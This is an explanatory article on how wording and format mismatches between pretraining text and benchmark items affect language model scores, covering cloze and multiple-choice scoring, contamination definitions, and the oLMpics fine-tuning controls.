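# Language mismatch between pretraining text and test formats, and whether fine-tuning before a test distorts what it measures

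## Pretraining text, test items and what a score can show

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to words in context. After "The early bird catches the", for example, a good model gives "worm" a high probability and "ladder" a low one. Developers train the model to predict words in a very large body of text. Researchers then test it on questions or puzzles, many of which don't look much like that text. A difference in wording or format between the training text and the test is called a language mismatch, and it can lower a model's score even when the model has the ability being tested.

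One remedy is to fine-tune the model briefly on examples of the puzzle before testing it. Critics reply that the model may learn the puzzle from those examples, in which case the score no longer shows what the model could do before fine-tuning.

### How a model learns and how researchers test it

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) describes its two main forms, one of which is next-word prediction. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words.) The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. It repeats this at every position in every passage. Nobody has to label the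 text, because the correct answer at each position is the next word in the passage.

The other form hides words anywhere in a sentence, and the model fills them in from the context on both sides. Given "The ___ bird catches the ___", it should recover "early" and "worm". BERT, which appears in many of the early studies of language mismatch, learned this way, while the GPT models learned by next-word prediction.

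Pretraining produces a base model, which continues or completes text and has not been trained to follow instructions. People can still get it to perform a task by phrasing the task as text to complete. Xiao and Zhu give the example of a comment on a travel website, "I love the food here. It's amazing!" To find out whether the comment is favourable, a researcher adds "I'm" to the end, gives the model the resulting text (the prompt), and looks at the next word. "Happy" or "glad" counts as positive.

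Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of data, which changes the model's parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that fine-tuning usually takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for a single task. The paper focused on testing GPT-3 without fine-tuning. In its few-shot tests, the prompt contained solved examples, typically 10 to 100. In its zero-shot tests, the prompt contained only an instruction. Both are forms of direct evaluation, which tests a model without changing its parameters.

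Researchers can also get an answer from a model in more than one way. Under cloze scoring, the researcher supplies several possible completions and counts the most probable one as the model's answer. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the options and the model has to name one, usually by its letter. The two formats give a base model different text to continue, though a person would hardly notice the switch.

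A benchmark is a fixed collection of such items with a rule for scoring them. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) reduces the method to one trick, splitting the data in two. Model builders may use the training split however they like, and their models are ranked by their scores on the test split. Both splits usually come from the same source, so a test score estimates how the model would do on new items of the same kind.

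### What success and failure show

*oLMpics* (Talmor, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) is a collection of reasoning probes, each a set of items built to reveal one particular ability. It illustrates its approach with the item "A cat is ___ than a mouse", which a model passes if it gives "larger" a higher probability in the blank than "smaller". A story might convey the same information about cats and mice in the sentence "The cat was much bigger than the mouse it had cornered." But the story uses "bigger", which is not one of the two options, and mentions the sizes in passing, while the probe states a general truth that people seldom write down. A model could have learned the fact from hundreds of such stories and still give "larger" and "smaller" similar probabilities in the blank.

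The cat item is grammatical, but an actual item from the size probe reads "The size of a airplane is ___ than the size of a house". The article is wrong because a program inserted nouns into a template. Talmor and colleagues name such grammatical errors as one possible source of mismatch.

Factual questions have the same problem. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, point out that a researcher may test a model with "Barack Obama was born in ___" when its pretraining text stated the fact as "The birth place of Barack Obama is Honolulu, Hawaii." They also found that rewording a prompt could change BERT's answer. Given "DirectX is developed by ___", BERT ranked Intel first and Microsoft, the right answer, second. Given "___ released the DirectX", the same model, with no further training, ranked Microsoft first. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the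 score from any one prompt is only a lower bound on the knowledge a model contains.

A model's success is therefore easier to interpret than its failure. Talmor and colleagues argue that if a model succeeds without any training on the task, we can infer that it has the skill. If it fails, it may lack the skill, or the phrasing may have got in the way. To pass the size probe, a model needs to know roughly how big things are, compare two sizes, and understand the sentence, and the score doesn't show which of these it failed to do.

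A good zero-shot score is evidence of ability once the tester has ruled out guessing and other shortcuts, and once it is reasonably clear that the items were not in the pretraining text. A model that guesses between two options gets about half the items right. An uneven spread of answers can also raise its score. In the data that Jiang and colleagues used, more than half of the answers to questions about a person's native language were "French", and a rule that always gave the most common answer for each type of question scored 22% overall.

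Later work gives further reason not to read too much into failure. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested models' knowledge of language both by asking about it in a prompt and by measuring the probabilities the models assign to words and sentences. The prompted answers were generally worse, and they agreed less with the direct measurements the further the question was from next-word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that failure on such prompts is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, 2025) examined 21 open models and found high accuracy with both methods, but no evidence that a model's answers gave privileged access to its own probabilities. The two methods may therefore measure somewhat different things even when both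 give good scores.

Unclear formats can confuse people too. Brown and colleagues write that zero-shot testing is in some cases "unfairly hard", and they imagine asking someone to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash" with no example to follow. The person might know every record and still leave out a column that the examiner wanted.

### The dilemma

Direct evaluation can therefore understate what a model can do. Fine-tuning can teach the model the test format, but it can also teach the ability it was meant to reveal. Suppose a model fails the size probe, trains on a few hundred labelled comparisons and then passes. It may have learned the sizes in pretraining and needed fine-tuning only to learn what the blank is for, or it may have learned from the labelled examples alone which nouns tend to go with "larger". The final score is the same in both cases. Talmor and colleagues tried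 to tell them apart by using small amounts of training data and adding controls, which are comparison runs in which the ability under test cannot account for the score.

Brown and colleagues warned more broadly that large models can learn accidental regularities in a narrow dataset that predict the right answers. A fine-tuned model can exploit these, so its benchmark score may exaggerate its grasp of the underlying task, even when the score nominally matches a human's.

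*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) opens with two students who both score 92% on an exam, though their marks may mean different things. A model's score likewise depends on the model, the testing software, the effort put into getting good answers, the sample of items, and what the model saw in training. Fine-tuning before a test deliberately changes what the model has seen, and how much that matters depends on the data.

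### Four kinds of training on test data

Critics sometimes object that a researcher has "fine-tuned on the test data". The phrase covers at least four practices, which fall under very different benchmarking rules.

The most obvious way training can distort a test score is by including the test items together with their answers. A model that has seen "A cat is ___ than a mouse" with the answer "larger" can answer the same item from memory in the exam. *BAITBENCH* (2026) calls this "the cardinal sin of ML evaluation", and nobody defends it as a way of measuring ability. It can happen by accident, since pretraining text comes largely from the web and benchmarks are on the web too. Searching the training text for exact copies of test items does not fully solve the problem, because it misses paraphrases.

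Training on the benchmark's own training split is different, because the model might study "A horse is ___ than a dog" and then be tested on the cat and the mouse. This is legitimate under the convention Hardt describes, and it was the standard way to use pretrained models before GPT-3. It becomes a problem when someone presents the result as evidence of what the model could do without training. Items from both splits tend to share a source, a template and quirks, so the model may benefit from regularities that hold only inside that benchmark.

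A researcher can also prepare a model with data that has the same task or format as the benchmark but doesn't come from it. For *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) prepared models for MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with about 100,000 questions from the training splits of other multiple-choice benchmarks. They call the broader practice "training on the test task" and say it "is not a malpractice". It breaks no rule about the test data, but it spoils a comparison between two models if one has had much more of it than the other. This can happen unintentionally, since developers often mix question-and-answer material into pretraining data.

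The last practice uses the test questions but withholds the answers. The model may train on the questions as ordinary text. In a more recent variant, such as *TTVS* (2026), the model answers each question many times and is rewarded for matching its own majority answer. The usual rules do not settle whether this is fair, because the model never sees an official answer but does adapt to the items that determine its score. *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data* (Dubey, 2024) compared training on the text of test questions with training on similar text from outside the test, across 25 classification tasks and three models. It found no evidence that training on the test questions inflated scores, but this result does not cover the variant with rewards.

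### Where contamination begins

Researchers use the word contamination for training data that compromises a test, but they disagree about what counts. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model of that name, counts training text as contaminated only if a test item is sufficiently present in it. The developers wanted to find text derived directly from test items, so they searched for approximate string matches. Under this definition, training a model on a benchmark's training split is not contamination unless some of the split's items overlap with test items.

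Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) define contamination much more broadly in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), which compared 30 models on the same scenarios with the same few-shot prompting. They counted a model as contaminated if its training had exposed it to the test items or to the evaluation distribution, the kind of data from which the benchmark draws its items. Exposure counted even when the developers had intended it because, they explain, a model with that training can no longer support a claim about what it does from a few examples in a prompt. They call contamination strong if the exposure was extensive and weak if the model saw only a marginal fraction of such data. They list T0++, which its developers had deliberately trained on a large mixture of tasks, as strongly contaminated for six of the scenarios.

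The wide definition remains in use. *DCR* (2025) counts exposure to a benchmark's training split as contamination, and even exposure to a fact about the benchmark, such as that 70% of its items are labeled "neutral". The definitions in *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) include a case in which the training and test data are two random splits of one benchmark, as the traditional method prescribes.

One researcher can see a run of fine-tuning as ordinary good practice while another sees the same run as contamination. Part of this disagreement goes away once they state what the score is supposed to measure. A score after training on the training split is a fair measure of how well a model learns a task from that data, but a poor measure of whether it could already do the task. Some of the disagreement, though, is about what tests are for. *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of AI competitions, holds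 that generalization should mean doing well on tasks entirely novel to the model, a standard that any training on the task would violate. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues assume that such training is acceptable or at least unavoidable, and look for ways to give every model the same amount.

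## How an unfamiliar format lowers a model's score

How much extra training a model needs before a test depends on how many marks it loses because of the test's format. The question may be worded unlike anything in the pretraining text, or the model may favour one answer word whatever the question. It may also split its probability among several ways of giving the right answer, or fail to connect that answer to its multiple-choice letter. Sometimes the model answers correctly, but the scoring program can't extract the answer from its output.

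### Unlikely wording

Rewording a prompt can change a model's answer. In *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022) measured this effect on factual questions. They used LAMA, a test set that turns entries from the Wikidata database into sentences such as "Michael Jordan was born in ___". For each type of fact, they wrote at least five prompts that a person would read as equivalent. On facts about which language someone speaks, BERT-large was right 3.90% of the time with its worst prompt and 65.44% with its best. Averaged over all types of fact, its worst prompts scored 23.45% and its best 46.73%.

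BERT scored very low with the worst prompt when tested on which languages people speak, but its score with the best prompt may overstate its knowledge. A prompt that happens to elicit a common answer, such as "French", can produce a high score even if the model has little of the knowledge being tested.

Errors in a question's wording can also lower a model's score. *LANTERN* (2026) added typing mistakes to the questions in several benchmarks and found that small models' accuracy on MMLU fell steadily as the mistakes became more frequent. Some of that loss may be unrelated to pretraining text, since a badly garbled question is harder for anyone to understand.

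### A preference for one answer word

A model gives some words higher probability than others even before it processes a question, so a wrong option can score higher than the right one. Suppose an item reads "Compared with a cat, a mouse is ___", with the options "larger" and "smaller", and the model gives "larger" a probability of 0.006 and "smaller" 0.004. Cloze scoring takes the more probable option as the model's answer, so the model gets this item wrong.

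To find out how much of this comes from the words themselves, the tester puts the same options into a neutral sentence, such as "Compared with the other one, this one is ___". There the model gives "larger" 0.009 and "smaller" 0.003. The tester then divides each option's probability in the real item by its probability in the neutral sentence:

- "larger": 0.006 / 0.009 ≈ 0.67
- "smaller": 0.004 / 0.003 ≈ 1.33

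The choice is now "smaller". Mentioning the cat and the mouse made "larger" a third less likely and "smaller" a third more likely, so the model did respond correctly to the animals. The error came from its general preference for the word "larger".

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) proposed this division for multiple-choice questions. It raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on ARC Easy, another set of school science questions. Many right answers in ARC Easy are stock phrases, so a preference for familiar phrases helps the model find them.

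The result also depends on the neutral sentence. If the probabilities after a different neutral sentence had been 0.005 for "larger" and 0.004 for "smaller", the ratios would have been 1.2 and 1.0, and the model would still have chosen "larger". Holtzman and colleagues usually used the last few words of the prompt as the neutral text, because the probabilities of answers without any context varied wildly.

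### Several wordings of the same answer

In the mouse item, the two options together have a probability of only 0.010. The other 0.990 is spread over everything else the model might write next, including "tiny", "small" and "much smaller". If "tiny" had 0.003 and "small" had 0.005, the model would have put a total of 0.012 on words that mean the mouse is small, twice the 0.006 it put on "larger". Of that 0.012, cloze scoring would count only the 0.004 on "smaller".

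A model can give a correct answer too little probability because other wordings of the same idea take some of it. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. Their main example asks what a human should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A model may well give the most probability to "Bathtub", which is not an option. That leaves less for "Whirlpool bath", a rarer phrase with much the same meaning. The wrong option "Puddle" can then score highest, even though the model gave more probability to baths overall.

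The researchers tested the idea by reversing questions. One item begins "The bar closed because" and offers "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM". GPT-3 gave "it was crowded" a higher probability, although bars usually close at a fixed time. In the reversed version, the researchers measured how likely the model was to continue "It was 3 AM so" or "It was crowded so" with "the bar closed". The scored words were now the same for both options, so differences in phrasing between the answers no longer mattered, and GPT-3 chose 3 AM correctly. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" made the answer far less probable in the original version but made almost no difference in the reversed one.

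Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main reason plain cloze scoring does worse than their corrected version. But across the whole dataset, reversing the questions raised the plain score for only four of the eight model sizes they tested, and for the largest it fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. The reversed sentences are less natural, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, put an upper bound on the effect of competition. They add up the probability on all the listed options and subtract the total from 1. If the leftover is smaller than the gap between the top two options, competition can't have changed the choice, even if all of the leftover belonged to synonyms of the runner-up. For example, if "Whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "Puddle" 0.35, the leftover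 is 0.10 and the gap is 0.20, so competition can't have changed the choice. In the mouse item, the leftover is 0.990 and the gap is 0.002, so competition could easily have decided the answer.

When the prompt listed lettered options and included one solved example, all six models put nearly all their probability on the options, leaving little for other text. If competition from that other text had been the main problem, accuracy should have risen. It did for models with extensive instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions. But two base models, OPT 30B and a smaller GPT-3 model, did best when the prompt left the options out and read most like ordinary text, so listing the options seems to have created a new difficulty for them.

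### Matching answers to letters

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) gives a very easy multiple-choice question: "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" The options are A for yellow, B for grey, C for blue and D for pink. To answer, a model has to identify yellow as the correct color and then match it to its letter. A base model that would continue "The color of corn is" with "yellow" may still give the wrong letter.

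*Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) calls this ability multiple choice symbol binding and found that it varies substantially between models. It suggests that training on computer code helps, because code is full of lists and dictionaries in which a symbol stands for something else. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) also treats choosing the content and choosing the symbol as two stages of the computation. A failure at the second stage lowers the score just as not knowing the answer would. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that smaller models have a particularly strong bias towards the letter A.

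### Answers the scoring program cannot read

When a model writes out its answer, a program must extract the answer before marking it. In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) gave four instruction-tuned models the same questions from seven benchmarks in five formats. One format required the answer in JSON, a notation that programs use to exchange data, with no other formatting. Phi-4 began 85.3% of its replies with a code-block marker anyway. The program could read only 2.8% of Phi-4's answers in this format, and the model's accuracy was 0.7%. Phi-4 did well on the same questions in other formats, so its JSON score is almost no evidence of what it knew.

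Qwen-2.5-72B's accuracy varied by an average of only 2.4 percentage points between its best and worst formats, compared with 76.3 points for Phi-4. Mehta limited every reply to 24 tokens, which left little room for the reasoning that one of the five formats called for. The limit, as well as the format, may therefore have made some of the answers unreadable.

The rule for scoring unreadable answers can also affect the result. Sakai, Nohejl and colleagues (2024), in *Toward the Evaluation of Large Language Models Considering Score Variance*, compared two Japanese leaderboards. One counts these answers as wrong, while the other assigns them an arbitrary label, which is sometimes right by chance. In their own tests, software that forced replies into the expected form raised one Llama 2 chat model's score on Japanese commonsense questions from 38.5% to 54.0%.

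### A causal account of the mismatch

Cao and colleagues try to explain why comparisons between models go wrong. A tester wants to know how the choice of model affects the score, but ordinary habits of phrasing influence both the text a model learns from and the prompts researchers write. If one model's pretraining text shares the prompt's phrasing, that model will score higher without being better at the ability under test. In causal inference, this kind of connection is called a backdoor path, because a common cause links the model and the score in addition to any effect of the model's ability. Cao and colleagues identify three such paths and the bias each one produces.

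**Prompt preference** is the effect of the sentence around the blank on a model's score. It made BERT's scores range from 3.90% to 65.44%, and it also changes which model looks best. When Cao and colleagues varied the prompts, the ranking of four models changed for 96.88% of the types of fact.

**Instance verbalization** is the effect of the name a tester picks for the thing being asked about. BERT-large answered Washington when asked for the capital of "the U.S.", but Chicago when asked for the capital of "America". For each of the four models, on average fewer than 40% of predictions stayed the same when the name changed. A tester could therefore get a misleading result even with an excellent prompt.

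**Sample disparity** is a difference in how closely each model's pretraining text resembles the test. The facts in LAMA come from Wikidata, which is closely related to Wikipedia, and BERT, unlike GPT-2, had trained on Wikipedia. This may have contributed to earlier researchers' conclusion that GPT-style models were worse than BERT at recalling facts. Cao and colleagues gave both kinds of model further training on 99,000 sentences, and varied how many came from Wikipedia passages that accompany LAMA rather than from general web text.

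| Further training | BERT-large | GPT2-medium | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.08% | 22.60% | 16.48 |
| All general web text | 33.08% | 22.11% | 10.97 |
| All LAMA's Wikipedia passages | 42.51% | 33.12% | 9.39 |

More than 40% of BERT's original lead over GPT-2 disappeared once both models had trained on the same passages. This is good evidence that the earlier comparison was unfair, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 had already learned the facts and scored lower only because the style was unfamiliar. The passages were chosen to match LAMA, so GPT-2 may have learned some of the facts from them. Prompt preference and instance verbalization are more clearly effects of language, because in those cases the model stays the same and only the wording changes.

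Cao and colleagues averaged each model's score over many prompts and names, which made rankings much more stable. Averaging requires an assumption about how much each wording should count, and they weighted all wordings equally.

### The same questions in two formats

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues came closer to isolating format by giving models the same questions in two forms. They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and divided them into those from before and after November 2023. Developers began to report putting instructions or question-and-answer text into pretraining around that time.

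Newer models might also do better because their developers used more compute to train them, so the researchers controlled for pretraining compute. They estimated each model's compute as six times its number of parameters times its number of training tokens. They then fitted a curve in which accuracy stays at the level of guessing up to some amount of compute, then rises with the logarithm of compute. A separate term gives the average advantage of newer models over older ones at the same compute.

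Two of their benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, normally use cloze scoring, which is based on the probability of the answer text. ARC Challenge contains school science questions, and HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage. The researchers rewrote both in the lettered format of MMLU. They also removed the letters from MMLU and used cloze scoring for it. The table gives the newer models' advantage in accuracy, where 0.010 is one percentage point.

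| Benchmark | Cloze scoring | Multiple-choice format |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.001 | 0.120 |
| HellaSwag | 0.012 | 0.114 |
| MMLU | 0.008 | 0.068 |

Under cloze scoring, the newer models had no statistically significant advantage on ARC, HellaSwag or MMLU. With lettered options, but the same questions and correct answers, they led by 12 points on ARC, 11 on HellaSwag and 7 on MMLU.

Memorized test items don't easily explain this pattern. A model that had memorized the answer to an ARC question should give that answer's text a high probability, so its advantage should also appear under cloze scoring. More likely, the newer models had become better at reading a list of options and naming a letter, which helps with any question in that format.

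Skill with the lettered format explains the gaps more easily than memorized answer letters do. A model could in principle memorize a question together with the letter of its answer, which would help only in that format. But similar gaps appeared on benchmarks that testers usually score without letters, and the gaps almost vanished after every model had trained on multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks.

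The experiment doesn't show that newer models know no more than older ones, because it compares models at equal compute and many newer models used more. Cloze scoring may also miss some differences in knowledge, given the weaknesses described above. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues draw the narrower conclusion that the usual MMLU score mixes knowledge with skill at multiple-choice questions.

### Making the pretraining text resemble the test

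Researchers can also reduce a mismatch by changing the pretraining text instead of the questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) introduced benchmark-targeted ranking, or BETR, which compares examples from the training splits of benchmarks with 10 million web documents. It uses numerical representations that place similar texts close together, and ranks a document highly if it is very similar to at least one benchmark example. The researchers then trained a small classifier to recognize high-ranking documents and used it to score the full collection, which is far too large to compare directly. By default, they kept the highest-scoring 10% of the text.

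They trained more than 500 models to compare this method with others. Models trained on the selected text matched those trained on a strong existing selection of web text with slightly less than half the compute, and those trained on unfiltered text with about a fifth. Scores improved on nine of the ten benchmarks the selection targeted. At 7 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, average accuracy on those benchmarks was 66.5%, against 64.8% for the existing selection and 63.3% for unfiltered text.

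Leaked test items don't seem to explain the gain. In a smaller experiment, choosing documents by similarity to training items gave an average of 62.3%, and choosing them by similarity to the actual test items gave 62.4%. Removing documents that overlapped with the test items lowered the average by only 0.2 points.

The improvement did not extend to 39 other benchmarks, where the model trained on the targeted text scored 44.2% and the model trained on the existing selection scored 46.3%. The effect was stronger when the researchers targeted one benchmark at a time. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, a model scored 48.8% when its training text was chosen to resemble TriviaQA and 15.6% when the text was chosen to resemble HellaSwag.

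That last difference is too large for style alone to explain. Documents that resemble trivia questions also contain more of the facts needed to answer them. The BETR results therefore show that a closer match between pretraining and test raises scores, but we can't determine from them how much of the gain comes from familiar language and how much from relevant knowledge.

### How sensitive recent models are

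Many recent models handle small format changes well, but larger changes still affect them. Instruction tuning seems to be one reason for the improvement. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that almost all the chat and instruction-tuned models it tested on ARC were less sensitive to the prompt than their base models. Solved examples in the prompt reduced sensitivity further.

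The way testers score answers also explains much of the older evidence that format affects scores. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven instruction-tuned models with 12 prompt templates. When they scored Gemma-2 on ARC Challenge by the probabilities it gave to the options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When they let it write an answer and had another language model judge whether the meaning matched the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to half a point. GPT-4.1-mini, scored by the same judge, averaged about 96% and also varied by about half a point.

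However, a steady average can hide changes in individual answers. Hua and colleagues had people check a sample of the replies. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Gemma-2 was either right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12 for only 52% of the questions.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, changed only the character that separates the solved examples in a prompt. Across 30 characters, the MMLU accuracy of each of three small open models varied by 18.3 to 29.4 points. GPT-4o scored 78.59% with "@" and 32.97% with "?". Its average was 69.30%, so most separators lowered its score much less than the question mark did. Llama 3.1 was no more robust with 70 billion parameters than with 8 billion.

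In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) reworded each problem about 20 times on average and tested eight open models. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of a set of school mathematics problems in their original wording. It solved 99.2% in at least one wording, but only 38.2% in every wording. The gap between these two measures averaged 74.7 points across all models and benchmarks.

That figure overstates the effect of a typical change of wording, because across many rewordings a model has many chances to fail at least once and, on multiple-choice questions, to guess right at least once. Thakur and colleagues report that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain, but a model that starts at 93.4% can gain at most 6.6 points. They used a language model to check that each rewording kept the same answer, and did not compare its decisions with human judgment.

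Ordinary changes to a test give a better idea of how far the effect has shrunk. In *DecisionPivot* (2026), reordering the options changed the tested systems' accuracy on paired items by at most half a point, and cutting the options down to bare labels such as "Yes" lowered it by 0.4 to 1.7 points. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), shuffling the premises of a reasoning problem changed GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Completely rewriting the premises lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5. Some of the rewriting reversed a relation, such as changing "the cup is in front of the plate" to "the plate is behind the cup", so the models had to do a little more reasoning as well as handle new wording.

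Superficial changes now lower scores by only a point or two in some recent systems, while a thorough rewording can still lower them by about ten. Wording also affects newer flagship models' scores on tasks with no single right answer. *AlienBench* (2026) asked models to invent alien creatures and scored how far the creatures departed from familiar life. Across six versions of the request, GPT-6 Astra's average ranged from 2.13 to 5.07 and Claude Opus 5.5's from 3.80 to 6.57. Each average came from only ten responses, so part of the variation may be chance.

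## Fine-tuning on a few examples to separate format from ability

A tester can give each model some practice with the test's wording instead of looking for a wording that suits every model. In oLMpics, Talmor and colleagues fine-tuned models on small sets of examples and measured how quickly accuracy rose. They assumed that a model that already has an ability needs only a few examples to overcome the language mismatch.

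The models were versions of BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019), which has the same architecture as BERT but was trained on ten times as much text. Their scores are outdated, but the problem of interpretation is the same for current models, and the oLMpics results include both clear cases and one that the method left unresolved.

Some recent work supports the assumption. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one. A change that small can add little new knowledge, so much of the ability was probably already in the pretrained model. *Bits That Count* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using description length, a measure of how much information a model takes from its training data.

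But a tester has to infer the reverse, that a model that learns quickly already had the ability. That inference fails if the task is easy enough to learn from scratch with a few hundred examples.

### The protocol

Most oLMpics probes are sentences with one hidden word and two to five possible answers. For example, an age comparison item might begin "A 24 year old person is ___ than me in age", give the speaker's age as 37, and offer "younger" and "older" as the possible answers.

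BERT and RoBERTa process such a sentence in two stages. The main part of the network turns it into representations, one long list of numbers for each token, including the hidden one. A much smaller network, the output head, takes the list for the hidden token and gives every word in the vocabulary a score. Talmor and colleagues set the scores of all words except the options to minus infinity, so that those words have a probability of zero. They then turned the remaining scores into probabilities:

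probability of an option = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all the options

If "younger" scores 2 and "older" scores 1, "younger" gets e² / (e² + e¹), or about 0.73, and becomes the model's answer.

The head learned to fill in hidden words during pretraining, so the model can take this test zero-shot. For fine-tuning, Talmor and colleagues froze the main network and trained only the head. This training could change how the head used the representations, but not the representations themselves.

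In most cases they fine-tuned on 62, 125, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 examples. Results from so little data can depend on chance factors such as the order of the examples, so they repeated each run with several random seeds and averaged the accuracies. They summarized the learning curve, which shows accuracy against the number of examples, in two numbers. MAX is the highest accuracy on the curve. WS is a weighted average of the accuracies that gives more weight to those reached with fewer examples. The weights, from 62 examples to 4,000, are 0.23, 0.20, 0.17, 0.14, 0.11, 0.08 and 0.07.

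Suppose one model's accuracies at the seven points are 90, 92, 94, 95, 96, 97 and 98%, and another's are 50, 50, 55, 65, 80, 95 and 98%. Both have a MAX of 98%, but the first, which learns faster, has a WS of about 94%, while the second has a WS of about 63%.

Talmor and colleagues also tried several phrasings of each probe and kept the one with the highest average zero-shot accuracy across the models. This removes some of the mismatch in advance, but the chosen phrasing may still suit some models better than others.

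### The controls

The output head has enough parameters to learn some tasks by itself, so Talmor and colleagues compared each learning curve with curves from runs in which pretraining could contribute less.

The no-language control removes everything except the blank and the things the model has to compare. The age item becomes "24 ___ 37", with the nonsense words "ya" and "blah" in place of "younger" and "older". The item no longer shows that the numbers are ages or what "ya" means, so the model has to work out the task from the labelled examples. If it learns as fast as before, it was not relying on the original wording, and fine-tuning probably taught it the task. Talmor and colleagues measure language sensitivity as the drop in accuracy, averaged over the learning curve with the same weights as WS. They adapted the idea from control tasks, in which a model has to learn arbitrary labels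 for words.

A milder control replaces only the key words with nonsense. In age comparison these are "age" and "than", so "than me in age" becomes "blah me in da". A model that uses the meaning of those words should learn more slowly from the altered sentences.

The baseline represents each of the first 20 tokens of an item by 50 numbers from GloVe, an older method that gives a word the same numbers in every context, and passes these directly to a similar head. The baseline has some pretraining, because GloVe derives its numbers from a large body of text. But it has no pretrained representations of whole sentences, so it must learn from the fine-tuning examples how the words in an item combine.

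In another test, Talmor and colleagues trained only the last layer of the head. If a model succeeds under this restriction, a weighted sum of the numbers reaching that layer is enough to pick out the answer, so the pretrained network had already computed most of what the task requires.

A large drop without language is strong evidence that a model was using the language, but a small drop is harder to interpret. A model may have learned in pretraining to represent 24 as less than 37, and a pair of bare numbers might be enough for the model to use that representation. The model would then learn quickly with or without the sentence, and the control would wrongly suggest that fine-tuning had taught it to compare numbers.

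### What the learning curves showed

The table shows results for RoBERTa-large and, on one probe, for BERT-WWM, a version of BERT trained to fill in whole words rather than pieces of words. The last column shows the drop without language, in percentage points.

| Probe and model | Chance | Zero-shot | MAX | Baseline MAX | Drop without language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age comparison, RoBERTa-large | 50% | 98% | 100% | 79% | 51 |
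| Age comparison, BERT-WWM | 50% | 70% | 100% | 79% | 15 |
| Object size, RoBERTa-large | 50% | 84% | 91% | 74% | 26 |
| Always-Never, RoBERTa-large | 20% | 14% | 55% | 56% | 5 |
| Property conjunction, RoBERTa-large | 33% | not possible | 87% | 49% | 4 |
| Multi-hop comparison, RoBERTa-large | 33% | 29% | 49% | 48% | 2 |

RoBERTa-large compared ages almost perfectly before any fine-tuning. When the language was removed from its input, it stayed at chance no matter how many examples it was trained on. Its success on this probe therefore came from pretraining.

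BERT-WWM reached the same MAX as RoBERTa-large, so final scores alone would not distinguish the two models. But BERT-WWM started at 70%, and its score fell much less when the language was removed. When Talmor and colleagues trained only the last layer of the head, BERT-WWM reached 85%, while RoBERTa-large still reached 100%. They conclude that BERT-WWM learned part of the task during fine-tuning.

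The fine-tuning examples used ages from 43 to 120 and the test used ages from 15 to 38, so neither model could succeed by memorizing pairs of numbers. Similarly, the size probe used animals for training and other objects, such as airplanes and houses, for testing, so fine-tuning could not directly teach a model how big the test objects were. RoBERTa-large scored 84% zero-shot on this probe, which is good evidence that it had learned something about sizes from ordinary text.

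Always-Never contains items such as "A chicken ___ has horns", with the options "never", "rarely", "sometimes", "often" and "always". RoBERTa-large scored 14% zero-shot, which is below chance, and 55% after fine-tuning. Pretraining seems to have contributed very little to this improvement, because the baseline reached 56% and RoBERTa-large learned almost as well without the language. On its own, the improvement would have been consistent with an odd format hiding the model's knowledge.

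BERT-WWM, the best of the models at 57%, may instead have learned mainly which answer usually goes with which template. It chose "sometimes" for every item about whether a dish with one food contains another. It hardly ever chose "often" or "rarely", although those were the right answers for 19% of the training examples. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 35.5%, and people scored 91%.

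The closing summary of oLMpics lists Always-Never among the tasks on which RoBERTa-large did well. This may be a mistake, since it conflicts with the paper's results and discussion.

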